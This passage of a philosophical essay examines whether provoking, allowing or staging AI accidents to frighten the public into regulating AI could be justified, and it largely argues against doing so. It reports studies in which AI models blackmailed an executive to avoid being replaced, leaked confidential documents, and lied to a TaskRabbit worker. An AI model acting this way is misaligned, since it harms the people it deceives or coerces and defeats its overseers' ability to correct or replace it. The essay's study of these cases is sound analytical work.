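Sterri and Skjelbred think accident leveraging is closer than automation is to using terrorism to create fear for a good cause. Igor Primoratz's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Terrorism* (2007) can test this comparison. He defines terrorism as the deliberate use or threat of violence against innocent people, with the aim of intimidating others into doing something they otherwise wouldn't do. The definition applies regardless of who acts or how good their cause is, so an act meant to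 save humanity could still count as terrorism.

| | Deliberate violence or a threat of it | Innocent victims | Aim of frightening others into acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoked accident | Yes, if it physically harms people | Yes | Yes |
| Staged incident | Usually not | Perhaps none | Yes |
| Allowing an accident | No, though the agent may want the harm | Yes | Sometimes |
| Accident leveraging | No | Yes, but the campaigner didn't harm them | Sometimes |

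A provoked accident fits the definition of terrorism, except perhaps for the element of intimidation. Terrorists normally want people to know that more attacks will follow unless they give in. A saboteur hides and makes no threat, and the public fears AI rather than him, so it's debatable whether he intimidates anyone. C. A. J. Coady's definition avoids this difficulty because it covers severe violence against non-combatants that someone uses to get political results by creating fear.

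Accident leveraging fits neither definition, since the campaigner hurts nobody. Robert Goodin defines terrorism much more broadly, so that even a warning about what other people might do can count if a politician uses it to frighten the public for political advantage. But his definition would cover much ordinary campaigning, and the encyclopedia calls it arbitrary. Sterri and Skjelbred's comparison therefore fits something that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support. Sterri and Skjelbred claimed only that leveraging was nearer to terrorism than automation was, but the comparison still makes leveraging sound more violent than it is.

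A saboteur might deny that the victims were innocent, because they worked for AI companies or paid for their products. The anarchist Émile Henry made a similar argument at his trial in 1894, after his bomb in a Paris café injured twenty people, one of whom later died. He called the customers accomplices because they were satisfied with the existing order. Even people who shared his view of that order could see that drinking in a café doesn't make anyone liable to be killed. Patients whose hospital happened to buy an AI system would be even less liable.

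Calling an act terrorism doesn't settle whether it could ever be right. On Primoratz's definition, terrorism is presumptively wrong, but an extreme case might still justify it, and few cases are more extreme than the threat of human extinction.

### When enough is at stake

Some deontologists think rights hold however terrible the results. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Most people find this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a more moderate view, threshold deontology, on which it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two others but permissible to do so to save a thousand. Some versions have one fixed threshold, while in others the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so killing someone is much harder to justify than breaking a promise.

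Saving eight billion lives would meet nearly any threshold, but a saboteur can offer only some chance of reducing the risk of extinction, so threshold deontologists have to decide how much a chance counts. If they simply multiply the number of lives by the probability of saving them, an act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is more than many thresholds would require. Almost any project connected with human survival could then justify killing somebody, and the right not to be killed would offer little protection. To avoid this, threshold deontologists would have to require both that the disaster be large enough to justify the act and that there be good evidence the act would prevent it.

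Other philosophers would say that the saboteur faces two evils and should choose the smaller one. Kai Nielsen, a socialist who judged political violence by its results, thought terrorism could be justified if it worked and if there were sound reasons to expect it to lead to less suffering and injustice than any alternative. He believed it had met this standard in Algeria and South Vietnam, where it accompanied a long guerrilla war. But he thought that small-scale terrorism, used by itself to provoke the public into action, was ineffective and often made things worse. A provoked AI accident would be much closer to this small-scale terrorism than to a war of liberation.

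### Dirty hands

On the political theorist Michael Walzer's account, the saboteur could be right to act and still be guilty. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) imagines a new leader who has promised to end a colonial war. The leader's forces have captured a rebel who probably knows where his side has hidden bombs in several apartment buildings. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people inside. Walzer thinks we should want a leader who would do this and know afterwards that he had committed a crime. Nielsen thought this was confused, because if torture was the lesser evil, the leader might feel guilty but wouldn't be guilty.

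Walzer wanted people with dirty hands to be punished for what they had done. Of the three views he discussed, Albert Camus's attracted him most. Camus admired the assassins in one of his plays because they kill for a cause and accept execution for it. Walzer thought the play exaggerated a sensible idea, and compared the assassins to people who break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. He admitted that politicians seldom have anyone to punish them this way.

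The saboteur can't follow their example, because if he confessed and went to prison, everyone would learn that he had caused the accident deliberately, and governments might abandon the treaty. He would have to escape punishment for as long as the treaty depended on his lie, perhaps for the rest of his life. A private saboteur also has no public mandate, unlike Walzer's leader, who won an election and acts on behalf of the public.

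Walzer later adopted the stricter view that only a threat to the survival of a whole community could justify such acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. He called such a threat a supreme emergency and argued that Britain had faced one early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close, so bombing German cities was justified at first but not later. People who expect uncontrollable AI within a few years could reasonably say that humanity is in a supreme emergency now. If they are right, Walzer's later view does not clearly rule out causing or staging an AI accident as a warning.

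### Necessity, success and last resort

All these defences require the act to be necessary and likely to work. Nicholas Fotion, a consequentialist much less permissive than Nielsen, says anyone defending terrorism has to show that the end is good enough, that violence will achieve it, and that nothing less harmful would. Primoratz would allow an exception only to prevent the extermination or expulsion of an entire people, and only with very good grounds for believing that terrorism would succeed where everything else would fail. He thinks there may never have been such a case.

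Preventing extinction is a good enough end. The other conditions are much harder to meet, since a provoked accident could easily change nothing or speed up the AI race. It would also hardly be a last resort while legislators are proposing strict laws that campaigners can still try to get passed.

A saboteur who waited until an accident was a last resort would probably find it harder to keep small. The case for causing one early is that weak systems are easier to contain, but at that stage nobody knows whether laws, treaties and public argument will work. By the time they have clearly failed, the available systems will probably be far more dangerous.

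Walzer thought it unreasonable to demand proof in a supreme emergency. He argued that if the alternative is unbearable, people may have to bet on a crime that only might save them. This is a serious argument, especially for anyone who thinks extinction is almost certain. But British bombing, whatever else was wrong with it, was unlikely to help Germany win the war. An AI accident could help bring about the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent, so the saboteur is gambling with everyone else's remaining chance of survival as well as his victims' lives.

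### Why consequentialists might keep a firm rule

In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that humans should refuse to do terrible things for the greater good, even when the greater good seems to them to require it. His other views might suggest that he would be open to a provoked accident, since he thinks consequences are what matter in the end and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it.

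His reason was that people run on "corrupted hardware". Evolution has produced people who sincerely believe that they should seize power for the good of the group, and who then use it to benefit themselves. If you conclude that you must kill innocent people to save the world, that is evidence that your own reasoning may be corrupted, and you should trust the conclusion less. Yudkowsky applied this to trolley problems too. He accepted that an AI without these biases might be right to kill one person to save five, but he wouldn't say the same of himself, because the puzzle assumes a certainty that no human can have.

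This argument adds to the unilateralist's curse, which makes harmful action more likely even when everyone's judgement is unbiased. If people are also biased towards plans in which they secretly save humanity, more of them will overestimate what an accident would achieve.

Effective altruists have given similar warnings about naive consequentialism, which means judging an act only by its obvious effects. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warned people working to prevent extinction not to feel entitled to do whatever it takes, because one person acting without integrity could damage the whole cause. William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations which justify harming people to achieve good results are almost never correct in practice. These warnings became much harder to ignore a few months later, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder,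 Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from customers. People still argue about whether his philosophy had much to do with the theft.

Consequentialists disagree about how firm the rule should be. Stephen Nathanson argues for an absolute ban on attacking civilians, because people would apply any exception for emergencies arbitrarily and too often. Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker would let people break even a very strict rule when nothing else would prevent a disaster. Their exception makes sense in general, but a rule that includes it would restrain almost nobody here, because anyone who considers provoking an AI accident to save humanity already believes that a disaster is coming and that nothing else will stop it.

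A firm rule against provoking accidents could allow extinction if a provoked accident really were the only way to prevent it. Consequentialists can accept that risk only if they think people are very bad at recognising such a case, especially when they badly want to act, and the history of political violence gives them good reason to think so.

### Moral uncertainty

People who aren't sure which moral theory is true have another reason to hesitate. In the comments on the 2020 post about inspirational disasters, one person said that such a contentious claim ought to be tested against several plausible moral views, including common-sense morality, instead of only a utilitarian one. Another thought it was fine to publish a short utilitarian argument without covering every theory, since the forum's readers would know it wasn't a call to action. A third pointed out that predicting a disaster's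 good effects isn't the same as approving of it.

The post's author replied that a disaster could be good overall if it prevented a worse one, and that denying this would be extreme even by common-sense standards. The author gave almost no weight to the view that such a disaster couldn't be good overall, and compared it to the view that pulling the lever in the trolley problem is wrong.

This is a fairly convincing defence of the post, which didn't recommend causing disasters, because most people can accept that a terrible event had some good results. It wouldn't work as a defence of provoking an accident. Many people who would pull the lever would refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, and dismissing the few who object to the lever doesn't answer the objection to pushing.

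Moral uncertainty matters most when the consequences are unclear. Suppose you are 90% confident in consequentialism and think there is a 10% chance that killing people to influence others is gravely wrong whatever the results. If you can't tell whether an accident would raise or lower the risk of extinction, consequentialism gives you no reason to cause one, and the 10% chance that it is gravely wrong is enough to decide against it. If you were sure that the accident would save millions of lives, which would require confidence about its political effects, the answer would depend on how you compared those lives with a violation of rights, and philosophers have no agreed method for doing that.

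### Developers and officials

Developers and officials have duties beyond everyone else's because of their jobs. Thomson notes that a trolley driver is responsible for the safety of the passengers and of anyone the trolley might hit, while a bystander just happens to be there. Thomson thinks both may turn the trolley, but that people are right to feel a difference between them. Foot similarly thinks it matters whether helping someone is a strict duty, like parents' duty to feed their children, or only charity.

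A developer is more like the driver. It built the system and invited people to rely on it, and it may be the only one who can repair it. An outside campaigner who notices a fault and says nothing fails to help strangers, but a developer that does the same also betrays people who trusted it. The developer's duties may be even stricter towards people who don't use the system because, unlike users, they haven't accepted any of the risk, just as a pedestrian hasn't accepted the risk of a faulty car.

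These duties include taking precautions. Even in war, an attacker with a lawful military target must take constant care to spare civilians and must warn them if circumstances permit. It would be odd if a company selling software in peacetime owed people less. The company may have to delay a release, recall a product or publish an embarrassing warning, and lose money by doing so.

Some AI executives believe that their industry has put humanity in danger, and they may feel that this gives them a special responsibility to save it by any means. In a similar case of Thomson's, the five patients need organs because the surgeon carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If they die, the surgeon will have killed them. Thomson thinks the surgeon still must not cut up the healthy young man. People who have endangered others can't put things right by sacrificing someone else. The executives also have an option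 the surgeon lacks, which is to stop building the systems they fear.

Officials have sometimes let people suffer for the sake of a supposed public benefit. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors hadn't infected the men, but they lied to them about their condition and kept them from getting penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The men trusted the doctors partly because the doctors worked for the government. The scandal led to much better protection for research participants, but that doesn't excuse what the doctors did.

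An official who let an AI accident happen could argue, following Walzer, that public office brings responsibility for results and that an official who refuses ever to do wrong may fail everyone. But officials can usually order an inspection, hold a hearing or publish what they know, so they will find it harder than private campaigners would to show that letting people die was the only way to get the public's attention.

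Suppose Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the American market, had instead approved it, hoping that injured American babies would persuade Congress to pass stronger drug laws. She might well have been right about Congress, but she would have betrayed the families who relied on her agency to protect them from dangerous drugs.

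## Staged incidents, open demonstrations and trust

A saboteur who couldn't accept the deaths of 200 patients might fake the failure instead. They would invent records to make it look as though the hospitals' AI system had killed patients, and the public would be just as frightened. Most of the objections about rights and consent would no longer apply, because nobody would have died, but the saboteur would still be deceiving the public.

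In November 1992 the American news programme *Dateline NBC* showed a General Motors pickup truck catching fire after a car hit it from the side. The segment was about trucks whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame, where a side impact could rupture them. NBC didn't tell viewers that its contractors had fixed small rocket engines under the truck to make sure leaking fuel would ignite. General Motors found out and sued in February 1993. NBC apologised on air the next day, and the head of its news division resigned within weeks.

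An engineer could have filmed the same crash with the same rockets and presented it as a test of what happens when leaking fuel ignites. That film would have been an open demonstration, whereas the broadcast was a staged incident. Because the pictures would have been identical, viewers could have told the two apart only if someone had explained the set-up.

In 1994 the US transportation secretary, Federico Peña, announced that the trucks did have a safety defect and that about 150 people had died in fires after crashes they would otherwise have survived. General Motors disputed this and reached a settlement without a recall. NBC's rigged test let the company talk about something other than its fuel tanks, though nobody can say how much that helped it.

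### What is wrong with a fake that hurts nobody

A staged AI incident would be meant to change the law, so it would manipulate a democratic decision by giving voters and legislators invented evidence. The false example would matter even if AI really is dangerous, as the stager might argue, because officials use examples to decide what to do. A fake incident involving a hospital system would probably lead to a law about hospital systems. If the stager had misjudged the danger, nobody else could correct the mistake, because the stager would have hidden the facts needed to do so.

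A single exposed fake would also weaken the true warnings that came after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous. They think the chance of a frightening incident within five years is 50% if AI is very dangerous and 5% if it isn't. If an incident then happens, they should raise their estimate of the danger to about 53%. Now suppose they learn that campaigners fake incidents, and think there is a 30% chance of a fake in the same period whether or not AI is very dangerous. If they can't tell a fake from a real incident, the same news should raise their estimate only to about 18%.

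Campaigners can lose credibility without faking anything. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that it is hard to use an AI accident convincingly in support of safety if you have done nothing to prevent it. At any hearing, somebody would ask what the campaigner had known beforehand. Most legislators can't check technical claims themselves and have to judge whether a witness is honest, so a bad answer could discredit a campaigner who was right about AI. People sometimes forgive a witness with a bad record. Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, became one of the industry's most damaging critics in the 1990s, but he was open about having worked for it.

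Sterri and Skjelbred see the same problem in their own proposal to use anger about automation. Some members of the AI safety community would have to speed up automation while others joined workers in opposing AI. The plan would be undermined if the public found out, and they leave open whether anyone could organise it in secret. For the sake of argument, they treat the community as something close to a single agent with an agreed strategy, but it actually consists of rival organisations and people who argue on public forums. If some of them left faults in place while others campaigned on the resulting accidents, the public would probably blame everyone, including campaigners who had known nothing about it.

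### Kant, Rawls and Sidgwick on secrecy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not make public the principle behind it. He reasoned that if a plan would fail once announced because everyone would resist it, the plan must threaten everyone. He added that a plan can pass this test and still be unjust, since a ruler with enough power can announce an injustice and carry it out anyway.

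Taken literally, the test forbids too much. Police can't announce an undercover operation, and a company that sends its staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks on them can't say which ones are fake. But both can announce their general policy, and the company's staff may even approve. A staged incident fails even if the test only requires announcing the policy, because if campaigners said they would fake an AI disaster whenever they thought the public needed one, people would start to doubt the real ones.

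John Rawls set a similar condition for the basic principles of a society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the people choosing those principles must assume that everyone will know them. This condition counts against letting a few people decide how governments treat AI on the basis of a principle that citizens may never learn. It doesn't rule out every secret act by a private person, because Rawls was writing about institutions.

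The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known philosophical defence of secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about this opinion too. Bernard Williams called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because a small elite follows one morality and teaches another to everyone else. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have defended Sidgwick. If only results matter, it is hard to see why secrecy would always be wrong.

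Sidgwick's argument would help someone who staged an AI incident only if the staging stayed secret. Suppose ten people know and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that all ten stay silent for ten years is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so there is about an 87% chance that the public finds out. A treaty to restrict AI would probably have to last much longer than ten years.

Sidgwick's view can also do damage when nobody acts on it. If campaigners are known to accept it, people have little reason to believe them when they deny staging an incident, since they would deny it whether or not they had done it. A consequentialist who wants people to believe warnings about AI therefore has a good reason to reject secret exceptions to honesty and to say so publicly.

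### The blackmail experiments

Openness doesn't guarantee that people will be convinced. One of the best-known open demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour is *Agentic misalignment*, a set of experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, a fictional firm's email agent that could send messages without human approval.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed the model to serve American interests. It then received emails showing that the firm was turning away from this goal and that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace it with a model that shared the firm's new priorities. Other emails revealed that Johnson was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him. In another version, the researchers gave the model no goal and said that its replacement would have the same priorities. They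 ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows how often some of the models attempted blackmail.

| Model | Conflict over goals and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model attempted blackmail. Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a separate experiment, all 16 models sometimes leaked confidential documents to a rival firm that shared their goal, even though the researchers had assured the models that they would not be replaced.

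*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had been excited by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, whose own test went wrong a year later.

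They thought the blackmail study had a similar weakness. The scenario put strong pressure on the model and blocked other ways of reaching its goal, so it revealed little about how often a model would do such a thing in ordinary use. They also suggested that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a model had contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend and wavered between them, nobody would call it a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down may be showing the same behaviour.

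Summerfield and colleagues also worried that results get distorted when people retell them. In one test of GPT-4, the model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep computers out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web on the model's behalf. Without those details, an open demonstration misleads people much as a staged incident would, even though nobody planned it. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stronger evidence because they took the risk seriously.

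Anthropic had already conceded much of this. Its researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They had added emails implying that colleagues had failed to change Johnson's mind and that the board could not be reached. They acknowledged that placing the affair so close to the shutdown might have led the models to connect the two, as an audience expects a gun on stage to go off. Even Fortune (2025) mentioned that Anthropic had set up the tests to force certain choices.

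Two results are harder to explain away. The researchers had adjusted the prompts using only Claude models, yet several models from other companies attempted blackmail nearly as often. They also ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. Out of 500 runs, it said the situation was real in 107 and attempted blackmail in 59 of those (55%). It said it was in a test in 324 and attempted blackmail in 21 of those (6.5%). If it had only been playing along with an obvious story, we would expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. But what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the researchers didn't control which runs it called real.

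Much of the disagreement goes away if we treat the study like a crash test, which shows what a car does when it hits a wall but not how often drivers hit walls. The experiments show that many models would attempt blackmail under certain conditions. Summerfield and colleagues are right that the experiments don't show how common those conditions are. The UK incident of July 2026 suggests that a model can put pressure on a person without a scripted affair to exploit, although that also happened in a test, with safeguards switched off.

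### The charge of fear-mongering

People who warn about AI also face suspicion about their motives. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he also urged AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

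Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to serve its own interests. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that a week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusations and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

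Sacks was replying to Clark's essay, not the blackmail study, but his suspicion could apply to both. An AI company can benefit from fear, because strict rules may burden its competitors and a frightening product seems powerful. But California's law on advanced AI, which Anthropic had endorsed, covers only developers of very large models, and hardly any start-ups train those.

Other researchers can check whether a model attempts blackmail, even though an experiment cannot settle an argument about motives. Anthropic published its code, so someone who thinks the company is scaremongering can run the same scenario, remove the parts that seem unfair and report what happens. Critics cannot check a staged incident in this way. If an AI company or a safety group were caught staging one, Sacks's accusation would be true of them, and many people would assume it was true of everyone else who had warned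 about AI.

### Whether a demonstration could do the work of an accident

People on AI safety forums have asked whether a frightening enough demonstration could persuade politicians and the public without hurting anyone. Something similar happened with cars in July 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a motorway near St Louis. Greenberg had agreed to this without knowing exactly what they would do. They cut the transmission as trucks came up behind him. Three days after *Wired* published his account, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the fault.

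The manufacturer already had a fix because Miller and Valasek had told it about the fault months earlier. The recall also cost far less than halting AI development would. Their demonstration is encouraging for people who want companies to repair particular faults, but it is weaker evidence about whether a demonstration could stop a whole line of research.

In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, while the worried experts put it at about 20%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most persuasive would be an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, which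 the sceptics said would raise their estimate to about 1%.

That is a tenfold increase, though it still sounds like near-total disbelief. A second finding, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the estimate to about 9%, and a third would raise it to about 50%. Three demonstrations by the same company using the same method would not be independent, so they would raise a careful sceptic's estimate much less.

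The sceptics also expected the evaluator's finding to affect them more than AI incidents that killed 100,000 people. That makes sense if they were considering what they would learn from each event. People can die because someone misused a simple system, whereas a system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown has abilities it would need to escape human control.

But the study was small, and people don't always react as they predict. Skilled forecasters may also respond to evidence very differently from voters, who might ignore a technical finding but be horrified by 100,000 deaths. A demonstration meant to persuade voters would have to be understandable to people who don't know what an evaluator does. Researchers could ask officials beforehand what result would persuade them to act, and design the test with their answers in mind.

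How persuasive a demonstration has to be also depends on its purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda, asks how controlled scenarios could serve as warning shots. It proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if they ever decide to. It argues that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be capable of one. A demonstration that left most officials undecided about extinction might still persuade them to build the switch.

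### A danger disclosed without an attack

Companies can also reveal a danger without showing it to the public. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to adopt those standards in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

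Three days earlier, ONCD, NSA and CISA, three US bodies that work on cybersecurity, had announced in a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

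This is close to what people hope a warning shot will achieve, and it had no victims. But the disclosure wasn't the only reason for the official response. President Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the change, and Britain kept its existing 2030 deadline for the most important systems. The new standards were ready to use, and adopting them didn't require anyone to give up a profitable product. Britain's confirmation wasn't wholly independent, since Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

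Keeping the details secret protected people from attackers but made the warning harder to judge. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the government would not identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain the problem were staying quiet. He wanted officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk. Without that, the public had to trust two companies and two governments.

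Anthropic had been able to say much more about two earlier findings, because neither affected systems in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post, explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Experts are often needed to check a small improvement to an attack, as with AES.

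A company can sometimes prove that it has broken a signature scheme without publishing its method. Outsiders could create new keys, choose some messages and ask the company to forge signatures on them. Success would convince almost anyone, but attackers would also learn which scheme to study, and the test wouldn't work for a weakness that falls short of a complete break. Sometimes the safest course is to let a few independent experts examine the method privately and then publish their opinion of it.

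### Conditions for an acceptable demonstration

Researchers who stage an open demonstration should disclose its set-up, including any help people gave the system and the attempts that failed. If they tried fifty scenarios and filmed the only one that produced blackmail, viewers need to know about the other forty-nine. The explanation should be part of the film or the headline result, because most people will never read an appendix. Researchers can withhold details that would help attackers, as long as they say they have done so and let qualified outsiders see them.

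Researchers also have to keep the system contained. The UK test of July 2026 was open in purpose and honestly reported afterwards, but it still reached people who had nothing to do with it. Researchers should check the barriers again for each new model, and should use a simulated network when they could learn as much from one. Miller and Valasek could have cut the Jeep's transmission on a closed track, where the pictures would have been less dramatic but there would have been no trucks behind Greenberg.

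Greenberg had consented to the experiment, but the other drivers on the motorway had not. A lack of consent can also be a problem when nobody is in physical danger. In 2025 moderators of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers wanted to find out how persuasive AI could be, which is worth knowing, but after an outcry they agreed not to publish the results. They could have recruited volunteers and told them that some of the comments they argued with might be written by AI.

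Reviewers from outside the organisation should examine a demonstration before the public sees it, and they must be free to publish an unfavourable verdict. An AI company shouldn't choose only reviewers who already share its fears, since Summerfield and colleagues' worry about a close-knit community would then apply to the reviewers too. For experiments on behaviour, reviewers could rerun the scenario with a harmless conflict in place of the frightening one, or give the model a legitimate way to object. Neither change would necessarily remove the danger, but the results would show how much of the behaviour came from the story.

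Finally, researchers shouldn't claim more than they have found, and they should correct journalists and allies who do. This is hard for people who believe humanity is in danger, because an exaggerated result may seem more likely to save it. The 96% blackmail rate is accurate for Claude Opus 4 in one scenario, but a campaigner who quotes it to a legislator should add that the researchers designed the scenario to produce blackmail, and that the rate fell to zero when they removed the threat and the conflict over goals.
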